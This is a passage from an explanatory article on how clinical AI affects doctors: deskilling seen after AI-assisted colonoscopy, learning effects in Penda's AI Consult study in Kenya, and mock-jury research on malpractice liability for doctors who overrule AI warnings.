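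This was an observational study that compared earlier patients with later ones, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have shown how much the rate changed anyway. If AI did cause the whole drop, it made doctors noticeably worse at a task they had practised for years. Even then, they may have been looking less carefully rather than losing skill, and could perhaps reverse that quickly. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from working out why a patient is breathless.

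In early results from Kenya, by contrast, clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without the tool. One reason may be that AI Consult gives immediate feedback on work the clinician has already done, so the clinician still practises, whereas the colonoscopy software highlights growths while the doctor is still looking.

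However, GPT-4o both gave the advice and measured the improvement, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it rates highly. They were also still using the tool, so the study can't show what they would do without it. Penda could find out by switching it off for a randomly chosen group and having physicians independently examine some of the same patients.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

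Doctors may also start to follow AI because it seems legally safer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock juries decided malpractice cases against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died, and 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the cancer. In both cases, jurors did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

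The jurors' view is reasonable, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has missed a chance to avoid harm. But they judged only disagreements in which the AI was right. A doctor who correctly overrules a false alarm rarely ends up in court, so juries mostly see the disagreements that ended badly. That makes them prone to the same hindsight bias that affected the physicians in Zwaan's study. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, probably because they then remembered that a doctor can't treat every alert as correct.

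Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. A defensive scan would find the breathless man's clot. But only about one in 90 of the breathless veterans with heart failure had a clot. If the AI raised the possibility for all of them and doctors never dared to disagree, they would scan about 89 patients without a clot for each one with it.

Legal pressure would probably make doctors accept more correct AI advice but also abandon more of their own correct answers. In the CORA study this would have raised accuracy, because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the doctor. With a less accurate system it would do harm, and the doctor might be the only person able to notice.

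Bernstein's group also found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. That information would help doctors decide when to disagree with the AI, and might help a jury understand their reasons.
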